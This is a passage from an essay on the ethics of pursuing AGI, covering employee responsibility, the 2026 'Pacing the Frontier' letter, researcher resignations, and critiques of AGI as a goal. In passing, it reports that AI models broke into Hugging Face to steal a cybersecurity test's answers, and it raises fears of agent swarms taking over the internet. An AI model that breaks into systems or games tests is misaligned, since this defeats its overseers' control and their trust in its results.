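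People alive today also have a claim not to die, even if more intelligent beings could replace them. It would be wrong to kill a family so that a happier one could have their house. Sutton might answer that succession could be gradual, with nobody killed, and his acceptance of extinction is conditional. He has said it would be OK if humanity were really holding the universe back. But a gradual and voluntary succession can be postponed, so it gives nobody a reason to accept a 10% chance of sudden death for everyone this decade.

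### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and was the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*. In September, he argued in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that a kinder-sounding argument for the same conclusion is more dangerous. He wrote that utilitarians in AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines.

Hendrycks means total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of pleasure minus suffering and count every sentient being's experiences equally. This theory implies that AIs should get electricity if they could enjoy more pleasure from it than people could. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed such beings in a paper on digital minds. Hendrycks describes a compromise in the paper that would give the AIs 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. He takes this as a sign of which group utilitarians would choose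 if they could not satisfy both.

Hendrycks worries about what employees at the companies might do if the public voted to keep people in charge of everything. An employee who believed that AIs with utilitarian values would create a far better future might release them anyway, accepting some risk to humanity. Hendrycks does not say that anyone at the companies is plotting extinction, and he allows that perhaps none of them would endorse it. He still calls the theory's influence a "severe insider threat", and suggests that the government block it once AI can do most AI research without these employees.

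He also proposes an alternative called Eigenism, which weights a person's concern for others by how closely they are connected to that person. Under this view, parents would be right to care most about their own children, and people would have no duty to give the universe to a machine.

The case is weakest where it links the theory to particular people. Hendrycks names several people at Anthropic with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and many of whose members lean towards utilitarianism. But much of his evidence is about whom they married or once lived with, which shows only that they know utilitarians. He takes his figures for how common these views are from a guess by Critch.

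Some effective altruists thought the description was fair. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on one of the movement's forums, called the article "well-informed" and urged the movement to prepare an answer. Others replied that effective altruists worry about extinction almost obsessively. They also pointed out that a utilitarian can want people to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. And they thought Hendrycks had assumed that impartiality is wrong because it leads to unpopular conclusions, even though it once led people to the unpopular conclusion that slavery was wrong. A morality based on connection has its own problem, because many people feel closest to their own race or nationality.

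Utilitarians disagree about how much caution their theory requires. If human extinction would end everything of value for billions of years, then cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify decades of delay. If conscious and happy AIs would carry on after people were gone, much less would be lost, and the argument for waiting is much weaker. Hendrycks's charge is plausible against someone who confidently expects such AIs to outlast us, but it doesn't fit the many utilitarians well who went into AI safety because they feared that extinction would end everything of value.

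Leading figures at the labs have since denied wanting to hand control to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic disavowed the idea and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that people should keep control by using aligned AIs to monitor others and stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz also found Amodei's denial consistent with all of Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disagrees, citing Amodei's essays and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control.

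That figure should not be added to Critch's, since someone may want a wise AI to govern because they expect it to look after people better than governments do. Mowshowitz makes the more worrying criticism, that the companies sincerely reject a handover but have no workable plan for avoiding one if they build superintelligence. Barak himself thinks people will lose control on the current path.

A rule against releasing a powerful model without outside approval would stop the employee in Hendrycks's example, regardless of their beliefs. Banning utilitarians would not fix the problem. It would require the government to judge employees by their moral philosophy, and it would remove many of the staff most worried about extinction.

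### Curiosity

When Geoffrey Hinton told Bostrom that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", he was admitting a motive more than defending his work, but one could build an argument from his remark. One could argue that understanding intelligence is worthwhile in itself, and that scientists should be free to pursue worthwhile knowledge. If the surest test of whether they understand a mind is to build one, then they should be free to build AGI.

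Hinton's words echo J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later said that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, makes the same comparison in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), where he writes that it is impossible to understand the company without imagining oneself among the Los Alamos physicists just after the first test explosion.

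Freedom of inquiry is a good reason to let people think and publish, but it has never entitled a scientist to experiment on others without their consent. Building an AGI that might escape control would be an experiment on everyone. The best reply is that nobody can tell beforehand which discoveries will be dangerous, so a rule against risky research would have stopped much harmless science. That was a fair defence of Hinton's early work on neural networks, but someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 10% can't use it.

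### Responsibility among thousands of employees

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point (both numbers are invented). That comes to 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 per employee if they share the responsibility equally. An engineer could object that she makes almost no difference, because if she resigned the company would hire someone nearly as good. That may be true of her and of each of the other 4,999. But each soldier in a firing squad of ten can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died without his bullet, and few people would conclude from this that nobody killed the prisoner.

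Dividing responsibility equally isn't right either. A chief executive can change what the whole company does. A researcher who finds a much faster way to train models contributes more to the risk than a payroll accountant does, and is harder to replace. Responsibility also depends on what people knew. An employee who joined Anthropic after it had told investors about existential risk can hardly claim not to have known about it.

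Safety staff such as Joe Carlsmith are the difficult case. At Open Philanthropy, a large funder, he led research into hypotheses that he sums up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. If he makes Claude more trustworthy, he lowers the risk it poses but also makes it a better product, which brings in money for the next model. His reputation may also reassure others who are considering a job there. Hubinger's work on alignment has the same two effects. Either man could be doing more good than harm, but to know that, he would have to estimate both effects and compare his job with the alternatives, including work towards a treaty.

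Because one resignation changes so little, employees may have a duty to act together that none of them has alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, their joint appeal to the US government, was a step toward such collective action. According to Thompson, the signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Signing means less from a chief executive than from a junior engineer, who can do little more, because he could slow his own company down, though it would lose its lead.

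According to Mowshowitz, Teslo told the New York Times that some people in San Francisco's AI industry would like an external force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own. This may be an honest description of how it feels to work there, but it is also a reason for them to help create that force and to tell their employers not to lobby against it.

### Should self-interest lower trust?

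People who build AGI can become extremely rich, and they make most of the arguments for building it. Vendrov says that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him at Anthropic three years ago and has since spread across the San Francisco Bay Area.

The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the popular suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors or shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he points out that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 respondents, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Alexander also notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman, for example, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's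 continued existence.

This is convincing about the warnings but doesn't support the justifications, because the academics who share Amodei's fear of AI don't necessarily agree that Anthropic should build it. Self-interest is a poor explanation of why someone would say his product might kill everyone, but a much better explanation of why he would then find the arguments for continuing persuasive. Soares asks whether it changes the moral equation to "get paid billions of dollars along the way", and leaves the answer open.

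A financial interest doesn't make a valid argument invalid, but several of these arguments rest on estimates that only the builders can make, and there it should lower trust. Outsiders can't verify a lab's claim that it is safer than its rivals unless they can inspect both. A lab that says its rivals will never stop has usually not tested that claim by making them a binding offer. The claim that joining did not speed up the race is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how the last ten years would have gone without Anthropic or OpenAI. In the invented example, a lab that puts its effect on the race at 2 points when it is really 4 will believe that it has cut the risk to 19% when it has actually raised it to 21%.

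## What have researchers done when they objected?

AI researchers who object to the pursuit of AGI, or to its speed, have mostly signed open letters, and a few have resigned. The letters have rarely committed their signers to do anything, and some of those who resigned soon joined another company to work on advanced AI.

### Six open letters

| Statement | Main signatories | What they asked for |
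|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | AI researchers | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Academics, technologists and members of the public | A pause of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4, which governments should impose if labs refused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Academics and heads of labs | That the risk of extinction from AI become a global priority |
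| "Right to warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom for staff to voice concerns about risk without punishment |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Academics, public figures and members of the public | A ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development |

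None of these statements committed the signatories to changing their own work. The pause letter came closest, because its request to stop applied to any lab a signatory ran. Elon Musk signed it and announced xAI less than four months later.

The 2015 letter was easy for researchers to sign because it called for more research. Within days, it led Musk to give $10 million to fund some of that research.

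The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, and no leading lab paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but people could have started on governance tools in 2023 without a dangerous model to study. In 2026 Amodei signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI.

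In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures made it much harder to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders had, but the signatories did not call on anyone in particular to act. None of the three signed the 2025 statement when it came out. Its proposed ban on superintelligence would have stopped work their companies were planning and, unlike the other five proposals, would have given the public a veto.

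### *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees of the frontier labs published their statement on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI's models had broken in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support work on the tools still needed for that option, without saying what those tools would be. One might be a way for American and Chinese inspectors to check that labs in each other's countries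 had not secretly begun huge training runs.

That evening Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Trask found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The shares are low partly because this was the first day and the staff numbers cover everyone, including people in sales. Senior scientists were much keener to sign. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines all did, as did Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

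Of the first 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 withheld their names. Some of them presumably feared trouble at work, even though Amodei had signed and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

Mowshowitz thinks the organisers won so many signatures by asking only for preparation. People could sign whether or not they wanted a slowdown now, and their comments show they disagreed about that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan.

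Nate Soares objected that the wording was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small chance of collapsing or a 90% chance, the authorities would close it. Its engineers, he said, would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack companies, while many signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The ambiguity may be a serious problem, because a government could deal with the hacking and consider the request met.

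A chief scientist's signature does not commit a company either. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Two years earlier, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth.

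In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, also resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a familiar pattern in technology companies: idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out, and the company breaks up their team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

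The "right to warn" letter followed in June. Its signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements like OpenAI's, to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signatories, including all those still at OpenAI, signed anonymously. They did not give a specific warning in the letter. By contrast, Frances Haugen, a whistleblower at Meta, had released thousands of internal documents, so outsiders could check what she said.

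Leike soon joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, so their protest strengthened two of OpenAI's competitors. Kokotajlo went into forecasting instead and wrote publicly about the dangers.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working to make models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Six weeks before he resigned, he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

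In seven posts on X, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. He called the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat on Slack.

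Coxon was fairly hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made easier to reach. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

Coxon released no documents and described no hidden accident, so this was not whistleblowing in the usual sense. His main evidence was what his colleagues believed, which outsiders could check only because several of them spoke up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and that it was unclear whether it would solve the problem at the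 present rate. He also said that the risk from present models was low, according to Common Dreams. Hubinger's reply is better evidence than Coxon's posts, because he runs the work he was describing and had reason to make it sound better.

Amodei reportedly agreed too, saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). By then Coxon's posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024.

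Common Dreams also quotes Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, who sided with Coxon. He wrote that many of his fellow researchers think their work could kill everyone. "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that," he added. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying" but said that no single company or country could solve the problem.

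Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, addressed the same subject in a video, though not in reply to Coxon. He put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected the video along with others from current and former lab staff. Palisade was looking for worried people, so the videos show that some people at the labs are worried but give little indication of how many.

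### Others who left

Turner had resigned from Google DeepMind in June for a different reason. The company had signed a Pentagon deal that he thought lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that Turner had spent months urging stronger restrictions and that about 600 Google employees had opposed the agreement.

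Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a senior research scientist, left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies because of the power they were accumulating. Josh Engels left DeepMind's AGI safety team and warned that AI could cause "immense harm" in the next five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026). Another former DeepMind researcher, whom other reports identify as Bilal Chughtai, said on 14 September that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out, according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

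Coxon, Engels, Chughtai, Hubinger and Nanda all signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. By mid-September, Coxon, Engels and Chughtai had left their companies, while Hubinger and Nanda had stayed. It isn't obvious whether those who left or those who stayed did more good. Turner, Engels and Chughtai worked on safety, and when people like them leave, the company keeps building with fewer staff to make the results safe. Coxon's departure at least removed someone who was making models stronger, although Anthropic can hire a replacement. Hubinger and Nanda also showed that a lab employee can now say publicly that AI may well kill everyone without immediately losing their job. In 2024, OpenAI employees who asked for permission to say such things withheld their names.

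### A pledge to stop work together

A few hundred resignations at once might slow a lab, though a single one hardly does. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge in which each researcher promises to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab promise the same. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The pledge is modeled on a moratorium in synthetic biology, where researchers stopped trying to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

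The organisers would first survey lab employees on which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign. They would then set up a website to collect signatures under real names and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. The website would show only the number of signatures from each lab, without naming the lab. A rising count might influence governments even if the walkout never happened.

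The proposal is frank about the obstacles:

- Employees who walk out could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay.
- Foreigners on H-1B work visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad.
- Chinese researchers could face scrutiny from their government as well as their employers.
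- The organisers would have to verify that each person works at a lab without alerting the lab, and there is probably no way to do this without risk.

The requirement that every lab take part is meant to address the fear that careful people will stop while careless ones carry on. But it also lets the least willing lab block the pause. If *N* is 50, and 500 people sign at Anthropic but only 49 at DeepSeek, nobody stops work. The proposal lists seven labs. Four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, accounted for all but 18 of the first 1,134 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. The other three, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would therefore have missed a threshold of 50 on that statement, even though signing it required no sacrifice. The comparison is a little harsh, because Chinese employees had no particular reason to petition the US government.

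OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how powerful a conditional threat can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days. But Microsoft had promised them jobs, and Altman's return also protected the value of their shares, whereas a walkout over safety would offer neither benefit.

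Researchers may not have this power for long. A commenter on the proposal suggested that progress might come to depend more on computing power than on researchers, and the proposer conceded that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. A lab could also continue any part of AI research it had automated during a strike. Nobody has launched the pledge. The proposer could not lead it and offered the idea to anyone who would.

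### Are the warnings self-serving?

Sceptics see warnings from AI companies as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon, who was leaving the industry and so had little reason to promote its products, denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better version of the charge, against Amodei rather than the employees. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei only asks for regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every lab to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

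Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them. He says that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's engineers, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

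METR's harsh review of Anthropic's risk report in October suggests that evaluators can keep some independence. Karpf is still right that they have no power unless a law gives it to them. Amodei now seems to agree, at least in part. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

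The charge fits the employees less well than it fits the companies' endorsements. The employees did not ask for a rule that would favour their own company, staff from rival companies signed together, and those who signed anonymously could not become famous for it. By contrast, OpenAI said the world will need to control the pace "at some point in the future", which left it free to carry on as before. Both OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models in September.

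The companies reply that no one can safely slow down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that slowing down together raises antitrust problems, because the law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination will require government support.

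Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate the difficulty of slowing down. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'," he told Reuters, and he thinks people doing something very dangerous should slow down. OpenAI's unilateral decision to hold back GPT-6.1 supports him. The need for coordination is a reasonable excuse for not taking a years-long pause, but a poor one for dropping existing promises. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) noted one such case when Coxon resigned: Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

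### Protests that changed a decision

The clearest success came in May 2024, after Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company and journalists reported on it. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from their agreements. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, a law that protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. These measures made it easier to object but did not change what the companies were building.

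Protests by Google's staff once ended a project. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025. In 2026 some 600 employees opposed a new Pentagon deal, and the company still signed it. The 2018 protest was larger, and Google had to give up only one small contract, whereas a lab that gave up AGI would have to abandon its main business.

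Whether Coxon changed anything at Anthropic is harder to tell. Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators within a week of the resignation, and they had started work by November. But he gave two other reasons for his essay. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He may have planned the essay before Coxon resigned, but he would also have had little to gain by crediting a critic.

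Amodei did not agree to stop. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, which he says does not require halting training. In November he again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is consistent with Amodei's view, since a problem can have a solution that nobody has found yet. But it leaves open how long Anthropic would continue without a plan before deciding that nobody could build AI safely.

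Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists and would ban superintelligence. Sanders quoted the insiders' warnings to support the bill, but Coxon's resignation cannot have prompted it, because they had announced it the week before. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it.

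On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two months before the accord, *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for nearly the opposite, because its signatories did not think companies in a race could control their own pace.

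They also wanted an international effort. The nearest thing so far is a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei says the White House has taken steps to establish. It would let Washington tell Beijing about an accident like the Hugging Face attack after it happened, but neither government could use it to check whether the other country's labs had slowed down.

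## Is AGI the right goal to set?

Most of the researchers who protested in 2026 objected to the pace of AGI research. Other critics object to the goal itself. Some think AGI is too vague to aim at, while others think it is clear enough and would probably kill everyone.

### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal because talk of AGI makes researchers worse at choosing what to work on. They describe six "traps" that such talk aggravates. They don't argue that AGI is impossible or would end in disaster.

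The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. OpenAI alone has used "AGI" in two senses. Its Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, but it reportedly agreed with Microsoft in 2023 that it would have AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that agreement, a system more intelligent than any scientist would not count as AGI if OpenAI gave it away. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the logic of the agreement "straightforwardly commercial".

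Vague goals also produce bad science, because researchers who never say what would count as failure can present almost any result as progress. One team reported that its model could connect particular objects with a wider visual scene, and called this evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the everyday word let the team skip asking whether the model did anything like what people do when they imagine.

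A third trap is to treat the goal as purely technical. Calling someone intelligent, like calling someone healthy, is partly a judgement about which abilities are worth having. People who design a test that rewards arithmetic and quick reactions, but not the ability to comfort a frightened child, have decided which abilities matter, whether or not they noticed.

Researchers may also adopt a goal because of luck or money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "goal lottery". The field neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Researchers may likewise pursue AGI for money, since companies pay well for work towards it.

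Developers take on "generality debt" when they promise a flexible tool and put off deciding what it is for. The term is modeled on technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by generality, including handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data, and coping with problems unlike those in training. A school that buys a "general" tutor may find out only later which kind of generality it bought.

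Finally, the people AI affects and experts in other subjects have little influence over the field's goals. Image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015, and according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, companies still hadn't solved the problem eight years later. The cost of computing makes the exclusion worse, because even leading universities have a fraction of the large companies' computing power, so the companies largely decide what the field pursues.

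Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them. For example, institutions could divide computing power more evenly among approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

The examples are good, but several have little to do with AGI. The researchers who wrote the most cited machine learning papers of 2008 also ignored possible harms, and few of them were trying to build AGI, so giving up the term "AGI" would not have changed that. Defenders of AGI could also reply that health is a vague, value-laden goal too, and nobody tells doctors to abandon it. But funders rarely choose what to support by appealing to "health" in general. They support specific projects, such as a malaria vaccine or a better hip replacement, and patients can say whether these helped. AGI would do less damage as a goal if it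 were also a loose name for a collection of aims that people could examine one at a time.

### Does a sharper definition help?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expected the reply that AGI is a good goal and just needs a better definition. A few months later, Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten groups worth ten points each and scores two of OpenAI's models, from 2023 and 2025.

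| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The equal weights are hard to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories would still earn nine points for its speed. He doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

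*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks for adequate performance in every area, because people with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually function badly overall. A geometric average, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 zero rather than 57%, because it scored zero for storing memories. No experiment can show which result is correct, since that depends on what someone wants the machine for. Choosing a formula therefore involves the values that the third trap warns about.

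Still, an imperfect definition is much better than none. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates this kind of definition highly because it builds on a century of test design and specifies exactly whom the machine has to match. Such a definition also lets outsiders contradict a company's claims. The table shows why anyone who announced in 2025 that AGI had arrived, meaning the equal of an educated adult, was wrong. The definition would largely address the first two traps if companies accepted it, but they have little incentive to.

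A definition of AGI can't establish that anyone should want it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Max Tegmark, who campaigns against superintelligence, both put their names to this definition. They can accept it and still disagree completely about whether to build AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues also make AGI look less central than its name suggests. They define three other kinds of AI, any of which might arrive before AGI. "Recursive AI" could by itself do all the research needed to produce better AI, "Replacement AI" would make human labour obsolete, and "Pandemic AI" could create a new pathogen. A government that waited for an AGI score of 100% before acting could be too late for all three.

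### Where the goal came from

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after criticising large language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the goal of building AGI to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to improve the human body and mind with technology, and extropians were the first transhumanists to organise. Singularitarians look forward to an intelligence explosion, and cosmists hope to colonise space and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to think more accurately, and effective altruists try to do more good. Longtermists give most weight to the people who might live in the far future.

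In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, explains why longtermists care so much about AGI. One estimate of the number of possible future people is 10<sup>58</sup>. Someone who simply multiplied the number of people by the change in their chances would rather raise those future people's chances of existing by one in 10<sup>40</sup> than save everyone alive today. By the same arithmetic, the harm that AI companies do now hardly counts if AGI might secure or destroy that future.

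The historical argument starts with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to control who had children. Some of them developed transhumanism, the more ambitious idea of creating a superior species to follow humanity, and genetic engineering later seemed to offer a quicker way to do it. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, also wrote a cosmist manifesto. DeepMind took early money from Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors and investors in effective altruism, mainly Sam Bankman-Fried.

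The connections between these people are well documented. Gebru also describes a convincing pattern in which someone warns that a rival's AGI could be a catastrophe and then starts another company to build a better one. OpenAI followed Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic followed OpenAI. Musk's xAI fits the pattern too, although Gebru is wrong that he announced it the day after the pause letter.

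The claim that these ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI is weaker. Turing and Good expected thinking machines long before extropianism existed. Gebru herself says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create the technology the companies now use, were not part of the bundle until recently. The $100 billion agreement also suggests a simpler motive, profit.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AGI, and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Torres replies that both camps want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. But that difference determines whether they try to build AGI or stop it, which is what the label was supposed to explain.

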